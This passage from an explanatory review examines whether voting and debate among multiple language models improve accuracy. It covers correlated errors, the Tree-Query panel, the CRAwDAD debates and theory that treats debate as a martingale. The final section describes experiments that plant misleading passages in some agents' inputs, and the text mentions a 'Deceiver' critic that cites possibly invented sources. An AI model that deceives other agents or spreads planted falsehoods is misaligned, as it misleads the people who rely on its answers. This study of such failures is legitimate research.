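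The nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were together right 72.0% of the time. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and the nine together would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. Some of these items are ambiguous, and "right" means agreeing with most of 100 human readers, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

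Voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes could not identify which one.

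Problems that every model gets wrong limit the accuracy of voting, because no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on them (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all the models fail together.

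Accuracy also matters as much as variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two agents both accept the same false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the agents' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Replacing an agent with a less accurate one from another family can raise the joint error even if it lowers ρ. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

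A tester can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking about a claim and its exact opposite in separate conversations. If two agents each accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. But if they accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Statistical algorithms can vote too, and *CauTion* (2026) found that a majority of them beat the individual algorithms.

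### When right answers split the vote

Causal questions can have several right answers, which creates a problem for voting that is not visible in yes-or-no examples. Suppose the severity of a disease influences the choice of treatment only through a doctor's risk score. An analyst can then remove the confounding by adjusting for severity, the score or both.

Suppose ten agents each propose what to adjust for. Two propose severity, two the score, two both, and four nothing. "Nothing" wins with four votes, and the group reports −14, although six of the ten proposals would have given +10. If each agent first computed the effect using its own proposal and the group then voted on the sign, the right answer would win six to four.

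In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers per question from Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, using causal questions with more than one valid answer. An invalid answer won the most votes in 226 (39%) of the 576 sets that contained at least one valid answer. When the answer a model gives most often is invalid, taking more samples only makes that answer more certain to win.

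Choosing answers with a program that checks them against the causal graph raised accuracy from about 30% to 42.1%. In that test, the program had the correct graph and applied the criterion Vaidya and colleagues used for grading, an advantage an ordinary user would lack.

### Tree-Query: a panel for every pair of variables

Tree-Query avoids split votes by asking only yes-or-no questions. Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, designed it to build a causal graph from variable names alone. For each pair of variables, a panel of agents considers four matters:

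1. Whether a back-door path links the pair. This is a path that starts with an arrow into the supposed cause, such as treatment ← severity → recovery.
2. Whether the two variables are independent, after blocking any such path.
3. Whether a hidden confounder affects both.
4. Whether one causes the other, and in which direction.

A fixed rule turns the answers into one of four results: no link, a hidden common cause, or an arrow in either direction. If the panel is confident that the variables are independent, the result is no link. Otherwise the rule checks for a hidden common cause, and then for the direction of an arrow.

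The "experts" on the panel are instructions to a language model. Ding and colleagues give full prompts for seven roles, including graph theorist, statistician and domain expert. For each question, a selecting agent chooses a panel, each expert answers only "Yes" or "No", and the system takes the majority answer. The statistician is told to assess correlations but has no data to calculate them from.

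Each pair gets its own questions, so a mistake about one pair doesn't change the questions about another, whereas the PC algorithm's early mistakes spread through its later tests. But a single misconception in the base model can still cause errors in many pairs. None of the four questions specifically covers whether an effect runs through a third variable, so the panel may also draw direct arrows for indirect effects, a mistake that Kumar and colleagues found to be common.

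### Why 55 experts may not be enough

Ding and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that Tree-Query gets a pair right:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − M exp(−2m(0.5 − a)²)

M is the number of questions, m is the number of experts who answer each one, and a is the highest error probability of any expert, which must be below 0.5. The exponential term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the majority of m independent votes is wrong. Multiplying by M allows for a mistake on any of the questions.

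With four questions, a 30% error rate and a 95% target, the calculation is:

m ≥ ln(4 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.2²) = 4.382 / 0.08 = 54.8

That makes 55 experts per question, or 220 answers per pair. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and calculating the majority's error exactly shows that 29 independent experts would be enough. With only seven experts, one for each published role, the Hoeffding bound is 1 − 4 × 0.571 = −1.28, which is negative and so gives no guarantee.

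The larger problem is the assumption that the experts' errors are approximately independent. Ding and colleagues justify it by arguing that, once the pair of variables is fixed, each error comes from the expert's own internal workings. This is partly reasonable for random samples from a model, since the randomness in one sample doesn't affect another. But the error rate must then be below 50% on every question about every pair. If a model usually gives the wrong answer for one pair, adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely. If the 30% error rate is only an average over many pairs, the experts' errors can coincide on the hard ones, and the bound no longer applies.

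*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) is the closest test of role-based experts, although its task was to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Ji gave GPT-5.5 Chat the same evidence in each of three roles: sceptic, advocate and domain expert. Across six datasets, the correlation between two roles' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, whereas independent errors would have a correlation of about 0. The advocate's and domain expert's errors were especially similar, with an overall correlation of 0.86.

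The agents had read one another's arguments before giving their final answers, which may have made their errors more alike. Rewriting the roles didn't remove the problem. Ji tried seven alternative sets of instructions, and the answers to 49 of 120 test items were wrong under the original set and every alternative.

These results make Tree-Query's independence assumption implausible for experts that share a model, though nobody has measured the correlation on Tree-Query's questions. If its experts shared mistakes in half of the cases, as in the earlier example, the majority would be wrong at least 15% of the time on a single question, so no number of experts could guarantee 95% accuracy for the whole pair.

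### A confidence score based on hostile arguments

In addition to the vote, Tree-Query runs the panel several times on the same question, then tests how well the answer holds up when three critics argue for the opposite one. The Contrarian offers counter-arguments, the Deceiver cites sources it may have invented, and the Hater uses emotional language. The panel sees its earlier answer and one critic's argument, then answers again.

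If r is the share of the first runs that gave the majority answer, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares that still give it under the three critics, the confidence score is:

c = (2r − 1) × (1 − average of |pⱼ − r| / r)

The first factor is 0 for an even split and 1 for full agreement. The second falls as the critics change the result. Suppose that 9 of 10 runs agree at first, and the shares under the critics are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

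- The first factor is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.
- The relative changes are 0, 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, which average 0.33.
- The confidence is 0.8 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.53.

This takes 40 runs of the panel for one question, not counting the critics' own work.

The formula measures the size of a change in agreement but ignores its direction, so an answer that gains support when critics attack it scores lower than one whose support stays the same. If agreement rises from 0.9 to 1.0 under every critic, the confidence is 0.71, the same as if agreement had fallen to 0.8. If agreement stays at 0.9, the confidence is 0.8. Counting only falls in agreement would fix this flaw.

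A wrong answer can also get a high score. If every run starts from the same false belief and no critic shifts it, the confidence is 1. The critics always argue against the majority, right or wrong. Comparing the scores of right and wrong answers would show whether resistance to the critics is useful evidence that an answer is right.

Low confidence can even turn a correct result into a wrong one, because the final rule uses these scores. Suppose two variables are unrelated and every majority is right. The panel finds them independent with confidence 0.4, finds no hidden confounder, and rejects the two possible arrows with confidence 0.3 and 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5, the confidence in independence is too low for the rule to stop there. The rule then converts the weaker rejection into an arrow with confidence 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which exceeds the 0.4 for independence. The bound doesn't cover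 this failure because it counts only wrong majorities.

### What Tree-Query achieved without data

Ding and colleagues compared Tree-Query with asking the same model about each pair in a single prompt. They used published causal graphs and a second version with the confounders hidden. The figures are structural Hamming distances, so lower is better.

| Model | Original graphs, single prompt | Original graphs, Tree-Query | Hidden confounders, single prompt | Hidden confounders, Tree-Query |
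|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.8 | 33.7 | 62.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 38.9 | 67.8 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-8B | 62.1 | 40.7 | 69.2 | 48.5 |

Tree-Query made about 20 fewer errors in every comparison, which is a large gain. But the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from voting, because Tree-Query also splits the problem into smaller questions and uses far more model calls. A fairer baseline would use the same number of calls to ask for a direct answer repeatedly, then take the majority answer.

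All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and well behind current ones. More importantly, the agents analysed no data. The results show how well a panel can reconstruct a published graph from variable names, but not how well it handles noisy measurements or missing values. Ding and colleagues present Tree-Query as a source of initial hypotheses for methods that do use data.

In a case study by Ding and colleagues, Tree-Query was given only the variables "diet" and "weight". It concluded with confidence 0.98 that diet affects weight, and reported confounding with confidence 0.67. Adding "exercise" to the list lowered the figure for confounding to about 0.24, and listing both exercise and metabolic rate lowered it to about 0.03. Only the list of names had changed, and nobody had measured or adjusted for anything, so these results don't support Ding and colleagues' interpretation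 that adjustment removed the confounding. A real study that measured all four variables could still have confounding from income or illness.

### Voting on mathematics problems with typing errors

Tree-Query's tests had clean inputs, so they can't show whether voting protects against noise. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 25 answers from one model and took the most common. They tested six open models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on four sets of problems. Each problem came in a clean version and in versions with stray punctuation, artificial typing errors or real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history.

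Averaged over all versions, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one agent to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. But the gap between clean and misspelt problems didn't close:

| Agents | Clean problems | Wikipedia misspellings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 60.6% | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 76.0% | 67.4% | 8.6 points |
| 10 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 8.7 points |

The accuracy gap between clean and misspelt text can also grow with the number of agents. On a set of competition problems, going from one agent to 25 raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 52% to 77% on clean text and from 44% to 66% on misspelt text, so the gap grew from 8 points to 11.

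Alavi and colleagues say that five to ten agents largely neutralise stray punctuation, but their averages support this only in a limited sense. With the heaviest punctuation noise, five agents scored 71.8%, better than the 68.8% that one agent scored on clean problems. However, five agents scored 76.0% on clean problems, so the noise lowered their score by 4.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single agent. Someone who compared only the first two scores would mistake the general benefit of voting for robustness to noise.

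One of their examples shows how a misspelling could mislead many agents at once. In a math problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. When "with four" was misspelt as "Width four", the model did not subtract the four eggs used for muffins and answered $26.

Alavi and colleagues suggest that noise pushes a model into the same misreading repeatedly, which would leave the majority wrong too. They didn't measure how often the agents' errors coincided, so this explanation remains unproven. All the agents in a vote read the same misspelt text, so giving each agent a copy with different misspellings would test the explanation. If the gap then shrank as the number of agents grew, the shared text would be a large part of the problem.

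## Testing whether debate corrects causal mistakes

Unlike in a simple vote, agents in a debate read one another's reasoning and may change their answers. These changes can correct mistakes or introduce them, so a tester needs to know more than whether accuracy rose.

### Scoring a debate by four outcomes

To see what a debate did, a tester can record each answer before and after it. Suppose five agents vote on 200 problems, debate them and vote again:

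| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 135 (right answers kept) | 5 (right answers lost) |
| Wrong before | 15 (wrong answers corrected) | 45 (wrong answers kept) |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. Another group could make the same gain by correcting 40 wrong answers and changing 30 right ones to wrong, but it would lose 21% of its right answers, compared with 4% for the group in the table.

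The earlier formula for accuracy after an objection also applies here. Subtracting the starting accuracy a from it gives the gain from a debate that loses right answers at rate b and corrects wrong ones at rate g:

gain = (1 − a)g − ab

If the first vote is right 90% of the time, the debate must correct wrong answers at a rate at least nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling.

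The baseline should be a vote on the agents' answers before the debate, because comparing an average agent's first answer with the group's final vote would credit the debate with a gain that voting alone can produce. Some answers also change when a model simply tries again, so in a second control, each agent should reconsider its answer without seeing the other agents' messages.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates corrections by whether any agent had the right answer at the start. In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 300 exam questions. The first vote was right on 217, and at least one agent was right on 252, so on 35 questions only a minority had the right answer. After five rounds of debate, the final answer was right on 229, a net gain of 12. But the number of questions on which at least one agent had the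 right answer fell from 252 to 229, so the debate also removed right answers that a better method of choosing among the agents' answers could have used.

### CRAwDAD: two models that debate when they disagree

The fullest test of debate on causal questions is CRAwDAD, in which Vamosi and Forkert ran two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions in CLadder, the set of program-generated yes-or-no questions. One model was Qwen3-32B. The other was a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The procedure has at most four turns:

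1. A randomly chosen model answers the question. Its instructions take it through writing down the causal graph, choosing a formula and calculating the result.
2. The other model reads this answer and looks for flaws. If it agrees, the process stops.
3. If it disagrees, the first model reads the criticism and either changes its answer or defends it.
4. If the first model defends its answer, the second replies, and that reply is final even if they still disagree.

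| Accuracy | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before | 93.77% | 89.80% | 71.53% | 84.16% |
| Qwen3, after | 96.24% | 93.51% | 80.35% | 89.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), before | 90.67% | 77.29% | 67.94% | 78.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), after | 94.62% | 89.06% | 80.04% | 87.45% |

Both models improved most on counterfactual questions, although DeepSeek-R1 improved almost as much on intervention questions. The models agreed immediately on 93% of association questions but disagreed on about a quarter of the counterfactual ones. Most disagreements ended in the third turn, when the first model conceded.

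The two models' scores after debate probably cover different questions. They differ by 2.0 percentage points, but if both covered the full set, they could differ by at most 1.5, because only 148 debates ended without agreement. Most likely, each model's scores cover the questions on which it spoke first. If each spoke first on half the questions, the debates changed about 740 more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

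The CLadder question about talent and effort, in which admission is a collider, shows how a debate can correct a causal mistake. Qwen3 first answered that talent does not affect effort, because the graph has no causal path from one to the other. DeepSeek-R1 objected that the correlation of −0.66 was substantial and answered yes. Qwen3 replied that the correlation came from looking only at admitted students, among whom high talent can make up for low effort. DeepSeek-R1 then conceded.

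Qwen3's argument holds in a simple example with 100 applicants, 25 for each combination of talented or not and hard-working or not. If everyone with at least one of the two qualities is admitted, 25 of the 50 talented students work hard, while all 25 untalented students do. Talent and effort are therefore negatively related among admitted students, even though they are unrelated among applicants.

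Vamosi and Forkert sort debates into four outcomes based on the first speaker's answer. They therefore count this debate as one where a right answer was kept, even though DeepSeek-R1 corrected a mistake. Across all disputes, the debates changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse.

### Confidence and persuasion

Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%, and their reported confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. This is partly because the instructions told them to be confident.

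A model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent reported higher confidence. Vamosi and Forkert could not tell whether the confident arguments were better or the models were reacting to the number. If the models were reacting to the number, a group could adopt a mistake because an agent reports high confidence in it. High confidence after a debate is poor evidence that the answer is right, since models that changed their answers often became more confident and models that defended theirs did not become less confident.

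Holding a debate only when the first model has low confidence would also be a mistake. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. Skipping those debates would have lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's arguments contained almost no reasoning. Of its 6,247 debate messages, 1,412 had 100 characters or fewer, compared with 11 of Qwen3's 5,986. Its private reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, but the system sent Qwen3 only the final messages. The short messages may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 persuaded Qwen3 less often than Qwen3 persuaded it, and longer ones might have made the debates more useful.

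### Mistakes that never reached a debate

If both models accept a mistake, the process ends at the second turn. On counterfactual questions, about a quarter of the answers led to a dispute, and about a fifth of the final answers were wrong. If a fifth of the disputes ended in a wrong answer, they would account for 5 of those 20 percentage points, and the other 15 would come from questions on which the models agreed immediately. A four-outcome score that covers only disputed questions omits these undisputed mistakes, so a tester should count them as wrong answers kept.

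The design makes such agreement more likely, because the second model reads the first one's solution before giving its own answer. Vamosi and Forkert suggest that models, like people, may skim a proof and endorse it. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a similar system in which two different models first answer separately, and unresolved disagreements go to additional agents. This removes the influence of the first answer, but if both models independently make the same mistake, they will agree and the debate will end. CRAwDAD's models are also related, because the distilled DeepSeek-R1 started out as a Qwen2.5 model, the generation before Qwen3.

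It is also unclear how much of the gain came from debating. The researchers did not compare debate with voting that used the same amount of compute, and extra attempts alone can help a lot, as they did in Alavi and colleagues' voting test. Deferring to the better model does not explain the CRAwDAD result, since Qwen3 alone scored 84.16% and even the debates that DeepSeek-R1 opened ended at 87.45%. But Qwen3 might have found many of the same errors by checking its own work. Answering all the questions took 380 hours, and the researchers had no time for such comparisons.

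The questions were easier than real causal analysis. Each one included the causal relationships and an instruction to assume there were no others. The models were also told that every question had a yes-or-no answer, so neither could decline to answer.

In one debate, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered which of two methods was more correct for finding how supply affects price when demand influences both but is unobserved. One method ignores demand and the other adjusts for it. DeepSeek-R1 chose to ignore demand because adjusting for it was impossible. Qwen3 replied that the question was about which method was correct in principle, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed. An economist with those data would want to know that neither method can estimate the effect.

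Finally, surface patterns in CLadder's questions can reveal the answers. CRAwDAD is therefore good evidence that two models can settle disputes about clean, self-contained questions, mostly in favor of the correct answer. It doesn't test whether they could correct a mistake caused by bad data or a false document.

### Why debate might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* offers a theory of why debate may not improve on voting. In its model, each agent has a number of imaginary votes for each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the votes. After each round, for every answer the agent has just seen, it adds one vote to that answer.

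Suppose each of five identical agents starts with 7 votes for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. In an average round, 3.5 agents give the right answer and 1.5 the wrong one. Every agent sees all five answers, so the expected chance of being right in the next round is:

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.70

A lucky round with five right answers raises the chance to 12/15 = 80%, and a round with only two lowers it to 9/15 = 60%. These changes cancel out on average, so the process is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one.

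Debate can make the final vote slightly worse. Before any discussion, the majority of these five agents is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 70% of the time on average, but chance in that round has moved all five toward the right answer or all five away from it. The new majority is right 82.6% of the time, averaged over all possible rounds.

The result holds only if each agent's chance of being right equals the average chance among the agents it hears, including itself. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition. Different agents may not, although their average belief can still stay the same. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and another 60%, each starts with 10 imaginary votes, and each hears both answers. The expected number of right answers is 1.5, so the better agent falls to 10.5/12 = 87.5% and the weaker one rises to 7.5/12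 = 62.5%, while their average stays at 75%.

### Debate against voting on seven benchmarks

*Debate or Vote* tested five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. None is specifically about causal analysis. The debate figures below are for the version in which every agent sees all the answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
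|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting had the best average for both models and needed far fewer answers. But most of the advantage with Qwen2.5 came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and a two-round debate scored 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led on those six, averaging 69.7% to debate's 67.2%.

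The accuracy of individual agents only partly fits the theory. It hardly changed over five rounds on most benchmarks, but Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A more direct check supports the theory better. When the researchers repeated the next round of some formal logic debates five times, average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of its previous value.

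In another version of debate, an agent that gave the right answer could never change it. With five rounds, this raised Qwen2.5's formal logic score from 50% to 68%. The method is impractical because it requires the answer key, but it shows how much accuracy ordinary debate lost when agents abandoned right answers. A usable version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, did better than ordinary debate but had a lower average score than voting.

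The method used to extract answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. When the agents had to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. CRAwDAD used a small language model to extract the answers, and a manual check of 50 outputs found no errors.

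### Logic puzzles and wrong majorities

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study of logic puzzles, found much larger gains from debate. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Agents assign a role to every character, then discuss the characters one at a time and revise their solutions. A majority vote settles each character's role, and a stronger model breaks ties. A puzzle counts as solved only if every role is right.

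| Characters | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

The first vote was a weak baseline, since it did worse than the average agent. Voting on each role separately can combine parts of different solutions into one that is wrong. But the average agent also improved by 22 to 42 points, which a poor voting rule cannot explain. Some of that gain might come from extra effort, since on a four-character puzzle each agent writes an initial solution, eight responses during the discussion and a final solution. Wu and colleagues did not compare this with ten attempts by an agent working alone.

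In the puzzle study, the strength of the models mattered most. Mixing different models helped modestly, while a second round of discussion or showing agents one another's confidence made little difference. The confidence result differs from CRAwDAD's, but the puzzle study measured how sharing confidence affected accuracy, not who persuaded whom.

Agents that began a round in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6%. Agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. These 2025 models were therefore much better at keeping a right consensus than at overturning a wrong one, which is the harder task when every agent has received the same bad input.

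Wu and colleagues also report that agents that followed sound arguments usually reached the correct answer. However, the model that rated the arguments' soundness had access to the correct solution, and its instructions tied high ratings to finding real errors, so the link between soundness and accuracy is partly built into the measurement.

### When reasons could make a difference

The agents in the martingale model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Real agents can check reasons, and causal arguments often include checkable facts. An agent that says treatment was not randomised because 400 of the 500 treated patients had severe disease gives the others a number they can look up. In CRAwDAD, overall accuracy rose from near 81% to about 88%, whereas it would have stayed near 81% if the models had only pulled each other towards an average. Some of that rise could still come from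 thinking about the question again.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more directly. They gave an agent another agent's reasoning with every mention of the answer removed, then measured how likely the agent receiving it was to choose the right answer. For two small models on two sets of questions, agents were more likely to choose the right answer after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning of the same length. This shows that agents respond to an argument's content as well as to the number of votes.

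If agents answer more accurately after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning, that doesn't show that they prefer true arguments. An agent that followed any reasoning it read would produce the same difference. A better test would compare both kinds of reasoning with a neutral message, to see whether a correct argument improves accuracy more than a wrong one reduces it.

Debate had a small advantage over voting when both used the same amount of compute. Ordinary debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 answers, and 60.1% compared with 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B, another open model. Much of the Qwen3 gain came from a set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate's advantage with Qwen3 shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

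In a separate control that helps isolate the effect of discussion, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step to the agents' first answers and to their answers after three rounds. Accuracy was 76.5% with the first answers and 78.5% with the later ones, so discussion added about 2 points. The researchers do not conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

Giving confident answers more weight could also help if confident answers are right more often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that, under this condition, the weighting makes the martingale drift towards the right answer. CRAwDAD's models did not clearly meet the condition. Zhu and colleagues trained models to report more accurate confidence and started debates with a more varied set of answers. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B then scored 93.2%, compared with 90.8% for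 voting and 84.7% for ordinary debate. Choosing the varied answers required ten initial samples per question, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training agents' criticism so that their private reviews of one another's answers favour correct ones. Both proposals take the martingale result for plain debate as given and try to add a signal that separates right answers from popular ones. In causal work, a statistical test on the original data could provide such a signal.

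### Debate used to build causal graphs

CRAwDAD's questions come with a causal graph, but other systems use debate to build one. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents that are given descriptions of the variables but no data. A decider proposes the causal links among three variables at a time, a critic looks for flaws, and an arbiter settles any disagreement. Each pair of variables can appear in several groups of three, so the system scores a link by how often it recurs. A model then removes links that an indirect path already explains. If the graph contains a loop, the system deletes the loop's lowest-scoring link.

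| Graph | Single prompt, distance | Three agents, distance | Single prompt, F1 | Three agents, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 133.2 | 92.8 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Hailfinder | 103.2 | 245.2 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The distances are structural Hamming distances, so lower is better. The perfect result on Cancer is weak evidence because the model may have memorised that graph. On the larger graphs, both methods in the table scored worse than a graph with no arrows would. The distance for such a graph equals the number of true arrows, which is 46 for Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, and 66 for Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network.

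Cai and colleagues argue that distance is misleading for Hailfinder because the single prompt left about 22 variables unconnected, while their system left none. But connecting a variable is useful only if the arrow is right, and the F1 of 0.14 indicates that most were not. The final graphs contained no loops, an improvement over two more elaborate baselines, but the deletion rule guarantees this whatever the agents say to one another. The experiments do not compare the full system with a decider working alone under the same rules, so they can't show what the critic and arbiter contributed. The MAC experiments did vary the amount of debate, and additional rounds brought little benefit.

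An earlier study seemed to show that an arbiter could sharply reduce invented causal links, but it measured inconsistency. *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery* (Sng, Zhang and Mueller, 2024) asked six models about 18 links in a graph of life-expectancy data. For each link, a model rated ten statements, such as that changing one variable changes the other, or that higher values of one cause lower values of the other. The study counted a hallucination when the ratings contradicted one another, so it could miss an invented link that a model rated consistently.

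Single models gave contradictory answers on 50% of the links on average. With two debaters and an arbiter, the average fell to 12.5%. That comparison overstates the effect of debate, because the arbiters were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two most consistent models in the study. Each gave contradictory answers on 5 of the 18 links alone, and on 1 to 3 as arbiter.

The debaters argued from texts they were given, not from their own knowledge. Sng and colleagues gave one a text stating that A strongly affects B but not the reverse, and gave the other the opposite text. In a separate test without debate, they gave each model a text that presented the original graph as true, and contradictions fell to 13.9%. Firm statements in the input, correct or not, may therefore be enough to make ratings consistent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test accuracy, and an arbiter that consistently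 reversed every arrow would have had a hallucination rate of zero.

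## Giving some agents misleading evidence

Yu and colleagues measured smaller losses under private exposure, possibly because discussion kept the error from spreading, or simply because the agents with clean inputs outnumbered the misled one.

### Matching the exposure

To separate the effect of debate from the effect of the number of misled agents, a tester varies how many agents read the false passage and runs each group in two ways. In the first run, the agents debate. In the second, called the exposure-matched baseline, the same number of agents with the same inputs answer separately and vote. Equally many agents read the false passage in both runs, so that number alone can't explain a difference in scores.

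Suppose an agent with clean inputs is right 90% of the time, a misled agent is right 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If one of three agents is misled, the majority is right when both clean agents are right, or when one clean agent and the misled agent are:

0.9² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.864

The same calculation gives 97% with no misled agents, 47% with two and 22% with three. If a debate with one misled agent scored 80%, the discussion would have lowered the score, because a vote without it would have scored 86%. The debate would still look robust next to the misled agent's 30%.

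### The MINT experiment

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, ran this comparison with honest agents. (A later section covers agents that intend to deceive.) Their dataset, MINT, has 1,142 questions of three kinds:

- Complex Web Questions asks for facts that take several steps to find.
- ETHICS asks whether most people would consider an action ethical.
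- WinoGrande tests common sense by asking which of two words fills a gap in a sentence.

For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement and then rewrote it eight times, as clickbait, a hoax, a rumour, satire, propaganda, framing and a conspiracy theory, and once with no set style. This produced nine passages per question and 10,278 in total.

Many of the passages are only mildly misleading. For example, one question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The plain false fact is that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which leads tourists to confuse the codes. This suggests Laos without naming it.

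Becker and colleagues therefore had two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, judge whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. The debates used only questions for which both judges passed the plain false fact, which left 98 factual, 114 moral and 183 common-sense questions. For WinoGrande, the passage only had to support the wrong answer. WinoGrande's sentences describe invented situations, and the judges seldom called an added detail false. An agent that accepts such a detail is arguably just using new information about the story.

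The experiments used three models, Llama 3.3 and the two judges. All are open-weight and much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a false passage does to one agent

Giving a single agent a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. To check that the falsehood caused the drop, Becker and colleagues also tried a true passage that supported the right answer, a false passage written for a different question, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, and filler with no content.

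The presence of extra text explains little of the drop in accuracy. The true passage raised accuracy, and the unrelated and empty texts changed it by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7 lost 19 points on moral questions after reading a false passage on an unrelated topic.

Style made little difference either. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with the plain false fact. The model that wrote the passage mattered more. On WinoGrande, plain false facts written by Llama lowered the three models' scores by 17 to 29 points, while those written by GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS lowered them by 32 to 50.

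The debates used only the Llama passages that passed the judges. On moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for all the plain false facts. The debate results therefore apply to effective misinformation, and a typical passage would do less harm.

### Debate against a vote with the same exposure

In each debate, three copies of one model spoke in a fixed order. The first agent proposed a solution, and each later agent either agreed or explained why it disagreed and offered a better one. Misled agents had the false passage in their role description, with no hint that it might be wrong. Becker and colleagues randomly chose which speaking positions received the passage.

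The study used two decision rules. Under voting, the agents voted after three turns each and continued for up to two more turns if they tied. Under what the study calls consensus, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer, even if the others disagreed.

GPT-OSS's results on the moral questions show the pattern clearly:

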